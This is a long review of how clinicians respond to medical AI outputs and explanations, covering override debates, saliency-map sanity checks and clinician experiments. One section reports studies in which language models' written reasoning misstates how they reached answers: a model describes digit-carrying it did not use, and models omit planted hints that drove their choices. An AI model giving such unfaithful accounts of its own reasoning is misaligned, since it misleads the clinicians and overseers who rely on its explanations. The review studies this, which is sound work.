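Physicians may be no more gullible about AI than about human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A doctor may therefore be as reluctant to contradict a tool they doubt as to contradict a senior colleague.

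### Learning from outcomes that a tool is wrong

A clinician who can't see a mistake in a single case might still notice over time that a tool's outputs don't match her patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented disease and drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had supposedly classified as highly or less sensitive to the drug. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because both groups responded the same way.

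| | Experiment 1: 105 physicians | Experiment 2: 118 physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients, as rated by physicians (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| The same rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
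| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. The drug would have raised each untreated patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to six or seven fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, the physicians thought that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in patients with the favourable label.

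Physicians may have given ratings of nearly 70 because 70% of treated patients recovered in both experiments, rather than because they trusted the AI. If so, they didn't subtract the recoveries that would have happened anyway. That would be a serious mistake about the drug, but it wouldn't explain why the ratings depended on the label.

By following the label, physicians also gathered less evidence that could have counted against it. In the first experiment, they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. Similarly, a radiologist who clears nearly every woman with a low score will seldom order the tests that could show the score was wrong.

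The physicians had some excuse for following the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease except what they learned in the experiment, and nobody had said that the AI was unreliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that following it may have been a sensible response to so much uncertainty. In practice, a doctor would have the patient's history and her own knowledge of the disease, but she would rarely learn the outcome within seconds.

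Experience with real software suggests that the problem extends beyond invented diseases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. As Sánchez recounts, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and couldn't add up the errors. A clinician can override a particular output, but the hospital is responsible for finding out whether a tool is generally poor.

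Routine use may also weaken the skills clinicians need to override the tool. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before their centres introduced an AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the drop is an early warning but doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill.

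### Defer, ask a colleague or inquire further

Philosophers disagree about what a clinician should do when her judgement and the output conflict. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) compares the main positions using an imaginary 75-year-old patient who is short of breath and has a small blood clot in the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, so blood thinners carry more risk. Guidelines don't settle whether to treat a clot this small in such a patient. An imaginary tool called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather monitor the patient without giving any drug.

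One position is that Dr Parker should defer to the tool. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree with equal confidence. They thought deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, since it had probably learned from several experts. Bjerring and Busch, who also favour deferring to a superior system, would expect a doctor to justify any departure from it. Pozzi and colleagues object that research often overstates the accuracy of AI, and that a good record doesn't make a tool an authority that replaces all other evidence. Dr Parker, for example, can see that the patient is stable and has heard that the patient fears the drug after a bad experience with it.

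Bjerring and Busch's argument is stronger than this objection suggests, but it applies to fewer cases. If the network they imagine has all the information that the doctor has, the doctor has no extra facts that would justify an override, and deferring is the best way to be accurate. PE-TER doesn't have all that information, and neither did the version of Transpara used in MASAI.

Laws and professional guidelines tend to take the opposite position, that clinicians must be able to overrule the tool. Pozzi and colleagues complain that these documents seldom specify when to do so, and warn that a needless override can cause harm. Their example is the 2015 crash on the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after someone overrode a computerised safety system. That case is little guide to how often doctors wrongly overrule medical software, and Pozzi and colleagues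 acknowledge that there is hardly any research on this.

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician must give an opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with software. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and that the second physician might recommend a third treatment. The rule also doesn't apply when the physician and the tool agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement may make the physician more confident in it.

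The delay matters much less in breast screening, where a woman can usually wait for another reading. In MASAI, every examination that the tool scored 10 got a second reading, whether or not the first reader agreed with the tool. This avoided treating agreement as proof, but only for the examinations the tool had flagged.

Pozzi and colleagues recommend finding out why the tool's recommendation differs from the clinician's judgement. The two may reflect different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence or different priorities. Dr Parker could look for more evidence, repeat a test or change the dose. She might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which would take some account of PE-TER's recommendation without following it.

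This position is the most useful because it raises the questions that decide whether an override is justified. In one description of the case, PE-TER compares the patient with stable, otherwise healthy people, for whom a full dose worked best. That is the wrong comparison for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so Dr Parker has a reason to override the recommendation based on facts the tool didn't account for. But if PE-TER has already accounted for the bleeding history, citing it against the recommendation would count it twice. If the only disagreement is over how bad a major bleed is compared with a larger clot, the patient's own view should carry a great deal of weight.

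The short course is harder to defend on the grounds they give. A treatment isn't better just because it lies between two recommendations. If the full dose was a recommendation for healthier patients, correcting that mistake might mean returning to monitoring rather than shortening the course.

Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard protocol for disagreements, because the causes vary too much. But this leaves the decision to the clinician's discretion, and they criticise the guidelines on overruling for doing the same. Meehl's warning is about people who have this discretion. A hospital could limit it by having clinicians write down what they know that the output doesn't reflect, and how strongly they think it bears on the outcome. The note would also help if anyone later questioned the decision in court.

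Such notes would let the hospital check its clinicians' reasons against outcomes. Sánchez suggests studying override rates as a safety indicator, but a rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose radiologists cleared 500 women with a score of 10 because the marked spot was unchanged, and four of the women were found to have cancer within two years. The observed cancer rate would be 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2%. That would just support clearing such women at a 2% threshold, and the hospital would no longer need an assumed likelihood ratio.

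## How an explanation is supposed to reveal a wrong output

A radiologist who sees that a tool has marked a metal clip knows at once to disregard the mark. Many people hope that explanations will make other mistakes just as easy to see. Berz's demand for interpretable outputs depends partly on that hope, and so does some of the appeal of the Explanation View. Four things would have to be true:

1. The explanation correctly describes what produced the output.
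2. Wrong outputs tend to have explanations that look wrong, and right outputs tend to have explanations that look right.
3. Clinicians notice the difference.
4. Once they notice it, they change their decisions.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it meets the first condition. They can test the first two by studying the software, but testing the other two requires experiments with clinicians.

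### Four ways to explain an output

To make the simplest kind of saliency map, software takes a trained network and one image, calculates how much the network's score S would change if each pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter (∂S/∂xᵢ), and colours the pixels with the largest values. If a tumour has already pushed the score close to its maximum, brightening the tumour slightly hardly changes the score, so the map may be pale there. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the effects over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one. Another method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network that keeps only a coarse grid of the image, so its maps show soft blobs.

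Other methods divide an output among the facts that went into it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists two of them, LIME and SHAP, alongside Grad-CAM as the most common explanation tools in medicine. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, which economists devised for sharing a gain among the people who produced it together. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of a malignant ovarian tumour at 10%. One patient's CA125 level alone would raise that to 30%, the solid part of her tumour alone to 20%, and both together raise it to 60%. CA125 adds 20 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30 points. The solid part adds 10 or 30 points, which average 20, and the two values add up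 to the full 50-point rise.

A tool can also show the doctor a similar past case. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, give the example of software that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy and displays another retina as similar as possible to the patient's. The doctor can then look for what the two have in common.

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. The written steps can therefore influence the answer, but the model doesn't have to rely on them.

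None of these methods simplifies the model. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them from interpretable models, which a person can read directly. A logistic regression for ovarian tumours, for example, has few enough weights to print on a card, and the weights that produce the risk also explain it. This explanation is always faithful to the model, but the risk can still be wrong, and Steyerberg's logistic regressions often disagreed about the same patient.

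### Does a saliency map depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of faithfulness. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects learning should change drastically. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

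Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation, produced almost the same map whether the weights were trained or random. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. Such a map could look convincing on a mammogram even if the network had not responded to a mass, because it could still trace the mass's outline.

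In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran similar tests on chest X-rays and also measured whether the maps covered the disease. Their score would be 1 if a map picked out every diseased pixel and no others.

| Source of the location | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight saliency methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
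| One average area, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of eight saliency methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Seven of the eight methods did no better than the average area, which doesn't depend on the patient's image. The eighth, XRAI, did better, but its maps changed too little when the researchers randomized the network's weights. A map can therefore cover the disease fairly well without depending closely on what the network learned.

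The randomization test can give different results for the same method. Guided Backpropagation failed it in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues but passed it on the chest X-rays. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that results depend on the task and the data, and that Guided Backpropagation also passes on images designed to have one relevant object and one irrelevant one. Nobody has a correct map to compare the saliency maps with, because nobody knows exactly what the network used.

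*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* applied the test to newer networks called transformers. Randomizing only the last block of each network changed the diagnosis for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet one method's maps stayed almost the same. The other method passed, but the paper notes that this shows only that its maps depend on the trained network, not that they fall on a lesion.

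Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and their colleagues compared seven mapping methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, they concluded that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

### The interpretability gap

Arun and colleagues recommend that developers train a network to locate a disease if they want to show where it is. Transpara already works somewhat like this, so a mark on its top-scoring region correctly shows where the examination's score came from. But the radiologist still can't tell whether the network responded to the region's ragged edge, its density or a few specks of calcium.

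A highlighted region on a heat map doesn't show which of its features mattered to the network, so the reader has to supply the reason. This is the interpretability gap, one of the main objections that Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised in 2021. Holm describes the objection and adds that people tend to confirm their own perceptions. A radiologist who sees a spiky edge inside the highlighted region will probably assume that the network responded to the edge, and the explanation will look sensible to her partly because she supplied that reason herself.

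Explaining an output by showing similar past cases has the same problem. Two retinal images may both show bleeding, but they may also have the same brightness and come from the same camera, so the doctor has to guess which similarity affected the output.

Holm replies that developers can add text that names the important features. This would close the gap if the text were faithful to how the model produced its output, which would also need testing. Hatherley and colleagues argue that highlighting even a relevant part of a breast scan gives a doctor little reason to accept the output, particularly if she disagrees with it. They are right about a region that she has already examined and judged harmless. If she had overlooked the region, the highlighting would be valuable, but only because it prompted her to examine it.

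### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's written reasoning often misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Reasoning that names the findings and connects them to a diagnosis may therefore seem to explain the output without showing how the model produced it. In one experiment the paper describes, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what such numbers add up to. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 papers on written reasoning. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the reasoning to describe accurately how the model worked.

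Even a careful reading of an explanation can't show whether it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect.

One way to test an explanation is to remove a finding it cites and see whether the answer changes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. For each step of reasoning, they blanked out the part of the question that the step relied on and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on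 six other models, and removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning was. In an example from Bolla and colleagues, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all three. Removing the jaw and palate findings did not change the diagnosis, but removing the heart defect did. The researchers therefore classed the facial features as rationalisation. But a doctor might diagnose the syndrome from the heart defect alone and still be right to cite the cleft palate as support. When several findings point to the same diagnosis, removing any one of them may not change it, even though together they determined it.

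Adding a misleading hint is a better test, because researchers can see whether the hint changes the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. It isn't absurd for a model to rely on a hint, but an explanation that leaves the hint out can mislead a clinician. If a referral letter says "probably pneumonia" and a model agrees, its reasoning may read like an independent opinion when it mostly repeats the letter. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but these omissions would matter even if the true rate of unfaithfulness were much lower.

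Smaller models may miss a change in the case. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited clinical details in exam questions, for instance by changing a patient's sex or turning "mild" into "severe". In 72.9% of these edits, the written reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so the unchanged answers are not errors in themselves. But a doctor would have read reasoning about a slightly different case from the one in the question.

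### When the explanation looks wrong, is the output wrong?

Suppose a man is too ill to leave his bed, so a radiographer takes his chest X-ray with a portable machine, which leaves a marker on the image. A network predicts that he will get worse, and the saliency map is brightest over the marker, far from his lungs. The explanation looks absurd, but he does get worse. The network had picked up a real pattern, because patients who need the portable machine tend to be sicker. His doctor would have been wrong to conclude from the map that he was safe. She could reasonably have concluded that the output gave her no new evidence, since she already knew he was too ill to get up and would have counted that fact twice if she had acted on the output as well.

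The surgical scar at Johns Hopkins is the opposite case. A scar can look much like a tumour on a mammogram, so a mark exactly on one looks like a sensible explanation for a high score. The output was still misleading, as the woman's earlier images showed. A more detailed account of the network's calculations would probably only have confirmed that the network had found something shaped like a tumour.

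Single cases like these don't show how often appearances mislead. To weigh an odd-looking explanation, a doctor needs its likelihood ratio, as she does for an unchanged spot. Suppose that explanations look wrong for 30% of false flags and 10% of true ones. For a woman with a score of 10, an explanation that looked wrong would lower the odds of cancer from 0.078 to 0.078 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.026, a probability of 2.5%, so a clinic with a 2% threshold should still recall her. One that looked right would raise the odds to 0.078 × 0.9/0.7 = 0.10, a probability of about 9%. Even an unfaithful explanation would be a useful warning if it looked odd mainly when the output was wrong, but someone would have to measure how often that happened.

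Some evidence suggests that bad explanations and bad outputs go together. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten language models on real hospital cases, for a total of 3,033 case-model pairs. Diagnosis and reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper concludes that the models were not just matching superficial patterns. But reasoning scored well only if it closely matched that of an expert panel, and reasoning that leads to a wrong diagnosis will seldom match an argument for the right one. A doctor at the bedside also has no panel's answer to compare the model's explanation with.

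The evidence from images is weaker. In 47 patients with brain scans, *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* found that saliency maps were less concentrated on the lesion when the network had outlined it badly. The correlation was 0.405, which means that many patients with a poor outline must have had a fairly normal map.

Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. By that measure, the wrong answers had the more faithful explanations. A likely reason is that easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, so models get them right and no single clue is essential. Consistent with this, the share of answers that changed also rose with difficulty. Whatever the reason, a doctor who could measure faithfulness and trusted only the most faithful explanations might do worse than one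 who ignored explanations altogether.

Wrong dismissals are the hardest errors to detect from an explanation. When an older version of Transpara gave a low score to a mammogram with a visible tumour, it had found nothing very suspicious to mark, so its explanation was much the same as it would have been for a healthy breast with a low score.

### Must an approximate explanation be wrong?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because they misrepresent how an opaque model reaches its output. Babic and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Methods such as LIME fit a second, simpler model to the first model's outputs, and the two differ unless the fit is perfect. Suppose the simple model matches the opaque one's output for 95 of 100 patients. For the other five, the explanation is of an output that the opaque model didn't produce, and a doctor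 may not know which five. Babic and colleagues call what the doctor gains "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and that a misleading explanation can make the cause of an accident harder to find.

Holm replies that science is full of useful approximations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but the law still explains why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. Barez and colleagues accept a similar standard for written reasoning. They think it needs to capture the important causes of an answer but not every calculation.

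This is a good reply to Rudin's "must", because an explanation that leaves things out can still be right about what matters. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressures, and can measure by how much. A radiologist with a heat map has no similar way to tell whether it is accurate for the patient in front of her. Holm concedes that explanation methods don't yet meet the standards of validated scientific models, but thinks it is too early to assume they never will. On the evidence so far, they don't meet those standards for single outputs.

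Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Babic and colleagues agree for some decisions, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, where patients are owed a clear procedure even if it is somewhat less accurate. For images, they think interpretable models could lose too much accuracy, and like Ghassemi and her colleagues, they would rather have regulators demand better testing.

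They also suggest letting clinicians change the input and see how the output responds. A radiologist could cover the metal clip on the image and run the tool again. If the score fell from 10 to 4, she would have fairly direct evidence that the clip had raised it. But the patch itself might change the score, because a partly covered mammogram is unlike anything in the training data.

### Auditing many cases

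Explanations are more useful for checking a tool than for treating a patient. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review of models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that many used features outside the lungs, including the marker that labels an X-ray as portable. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports maps that highlight surgical staples, pen marks and traces left by particular scanners.

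An auditor can use unreliable maps because she doesn't have to trust any single one. Suppose she draws maps for 1,000 false flags and 300 highlight staples. Some of the 300 may be unfaithful, but the pattern suggests that staples are causing false flags. She can test this by editing the staples out of the images and having the model score them again. If most of the false flags disappear, she has found a fault, whether or not the maps were faithful. Babic and colleagues criticize explanations but accept using them this way, to generate hypotheses and improve a system. A doctor with one patient has only one map and usually can't run the test.

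An audit can still help her. If the hospital tells its radiologists that the tool often flags staples, they can discount a mark on a staple without further explanation. But this kind of audit finds only faults that show up as a place on the image. If a network uses the right part of the image but misclassifies it, as with the scar, its maps will look normal however many the auditor examines.

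## Experiments on explanations and wrong outputs

An explanation that looks wrong protects a patient only if her clinician notices and decides differently. Researchers can test whether this happens by giving clinicians right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and counting the correct decisions. A relevant experiment has to report the clinicians' accuracy separately for each of these four combinations.

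Some experiments include no wrong outputs. In the pilot study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would have done well.

### How average accuracy can rise while errors go unnoticed

Let e be the tool's error rate, and let the gain be clinicians' accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without it. The average effect of the explanation is then

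net gain = (1 − e) × gain when right + e × gain when wrong.

Suppose an explanation makes clinicians more willing to follow every output, so that their accuracy rises by 5 percentage points when the tool is right and falls by 20 when it is wrong. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, the net gain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5 points. Clinicians do better on average even though they miss more of the tool's errors. At an error rate of 20% the net gain is zero, and at 30% accuracy falls by 2.5 points. A rise in average accuracy is therefore not evidence that explanations help clinicians catch the tool's errors. Such evidence would have to show that accuracy rises in the cases where the tool is wrong.

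An experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, provides figures for the formula. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, opening the image before seeing advice from a supposed AI tool. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Some physicians got local explanations, which were boxes around the suspicious areas of the patient's image. Others got global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. A panel of radiologists prepared both kinds to imitate a good tool.

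| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | Correct diagnoses when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local (box on the image) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (typical example) | 85.3% | 26.1% |
| Difference | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |

For a tool that errs in 10% of cases, switching from global to local explanations would raise average accuracy by 0.9 × 7.5 − 0.1 × 2.5, or 6.5 points. Local explanations would give higher average accuracy at any error rate below 75%. But when the advice was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation. Their accuracy in those cases was 2.5 points lower with local explanations, which could easily be chance, so local explanations may not have made errors harder to catch, but there is no sign that they helped.

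Physicians with local explanations also accepted the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests they were checking it less. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show how much either kind of explanation adds to the advice alone.

### Do clinicians react when an explanation looks absurd?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include such a group. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The explanations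 were heat maps over the chest X-rays.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The extra 1.5 points is a net gain across all cases, including those where the model was wrong.

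The researchers also used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. One of these predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which do not show whether the lungs are infected. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help them recover. In one case, the patient did not have pneumonia and the map highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

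This result is hard to reconcile with the hope that explanations will expose errors, because these maps showed the fault about as plainly as a map can. Jabbour commented that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A clinician who doesn't know that the colours show what drove the prediction has no reason to worry when they fall on a collarbone. Another may notice the bones but still find the prediction plausible because pneumonia is common in old people, in which case she would be counting the patient's age twice.

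Saliency maps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

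Clinicians do take some notice of explanations, however. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that recommends insulin doses and lists the ten facts about the patient that most affected each recommendation. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first unaided, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the explanation too. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The improvement after adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each stage.

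For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with nonsense by shuffling the facts and their supposed effects on the dose. Experts checked that no item in the shuffled explanations was medically plausible. The tool's benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the four junior clinicians, so the content of the explanations mattered, not just their presence.

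This result is only partly encouraging. The clinicians were reacting to a bad explanation, which didn't indicate whether the dose was right, and the juniors did worse as a result. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the decline may be doctors becoming less sure of a dose when the reasons for it made no sense, as careful doctors should. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment was too small to separate these effects.

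### Good explanations of wrong outputs

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated the quality of an explanation from the correctness of the output. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. All had been trained to read chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. For every image, a tool suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in varying order. The researchers told them that each set came from a different model, but the same network made all the predictions. They chose the images so that the network was right in 70% of cases.

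Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be largely correct even when the output is wrong. For instance, it might accurately describe a hazy patch at the base of the left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Factual correctness is also separate from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its output.

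Participants used the quality of the explanation as a clue to whether the output was right. When right outputs came with the better explanations and wrong outputs with the worse ones, a saliency map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When the pairing was reversed, accuracy with saliency maps fell by 4.9 points and was lower than with no map. In one example, the tool wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. Participants who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the mistake.

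So some clinicians can tell a good explanation from a poor one, at least when they see a map and text together. But a doctor with one patient doesn't know whether a well-explained output is right, and her skill at judging explanations makes a good explanation of a wrong output more dangerous.

### Written explanations

Text alone was the most persuasive format in the same experiment. When the tool was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map. When the tool was wrong but the text was fairly correct, they were about 10% more likely to accept the output than people who saw no explanation. When the tool was right but its explanation was in the worse half, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with maps. This pattern was consistent with participants agreeing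 with the tool more often in general when they saw text, at 67.3% compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats.

On average, participants ranked the text explanations first and the saliency maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would probably have picked the text, which made them worst at catching errors.

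The best result for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

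| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

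Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists shown the list usually followed its first diagnosis even when it was wrong, perhaps because five options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. But compared with the short answer, the reasoning didn't help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. Both groups followed about 30% of them.

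The radiologists who saw the reasoning were still 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer, but part of that advantage probably came from GPT-4's answers being more accurate. Asking the model to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One more right answer in 20 could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows it by up to 5 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, a difference that was not significant. However, that comparison discards many cases, and radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the output and explanation were correct.

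Step-by-step reasoning therefore plausibly helps radiologists, though mainly by making them more willing to accept a correct diagnosis. The evidence about errors is limited because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the cases it reasoned through. The 30% figure could have been quite different with four other mistakes.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

These explanations may be weak because of their design. A heat map leaves the doctor to guess what the network detected, and GPT-4's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a tool that avoids much of this, described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The tool searches a magnified image of a mole for features that dermatologists already use, such as thick branching lines or grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma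 if it finds at least two. The explanation names the features and outlines each one on the image.

In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images as melanoma or nevus, a harmless mole. They worked first without AI, then with the tool's diagnosis, then with its explanation as well.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
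| Agreement with the tool | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the tool when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations raised accuracy by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance, but they increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the tool's decisions by 18%. On images where the tool was wrong, the explanations lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 32.1%, because there were only two possible diagnoses and everyone who agreed with the tool was wrong. This fall was not statistically significant either, but the confidence interval runs from 10.9 points worse to 1.2 points better, so a useful improvement is unlikely.

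The average hardly moved because increased agreement with wrong outputs offset much of the gain from increased agreement with right ones. If the tool was wrong on about 19% of the images, as its test results suggest, the published figures imply that agreement with right outputs rose by a little under 2 points. The formula then gives a net gain of roughly 0.81 × 1.8 − 0.19 × 4.8, or about half a point.

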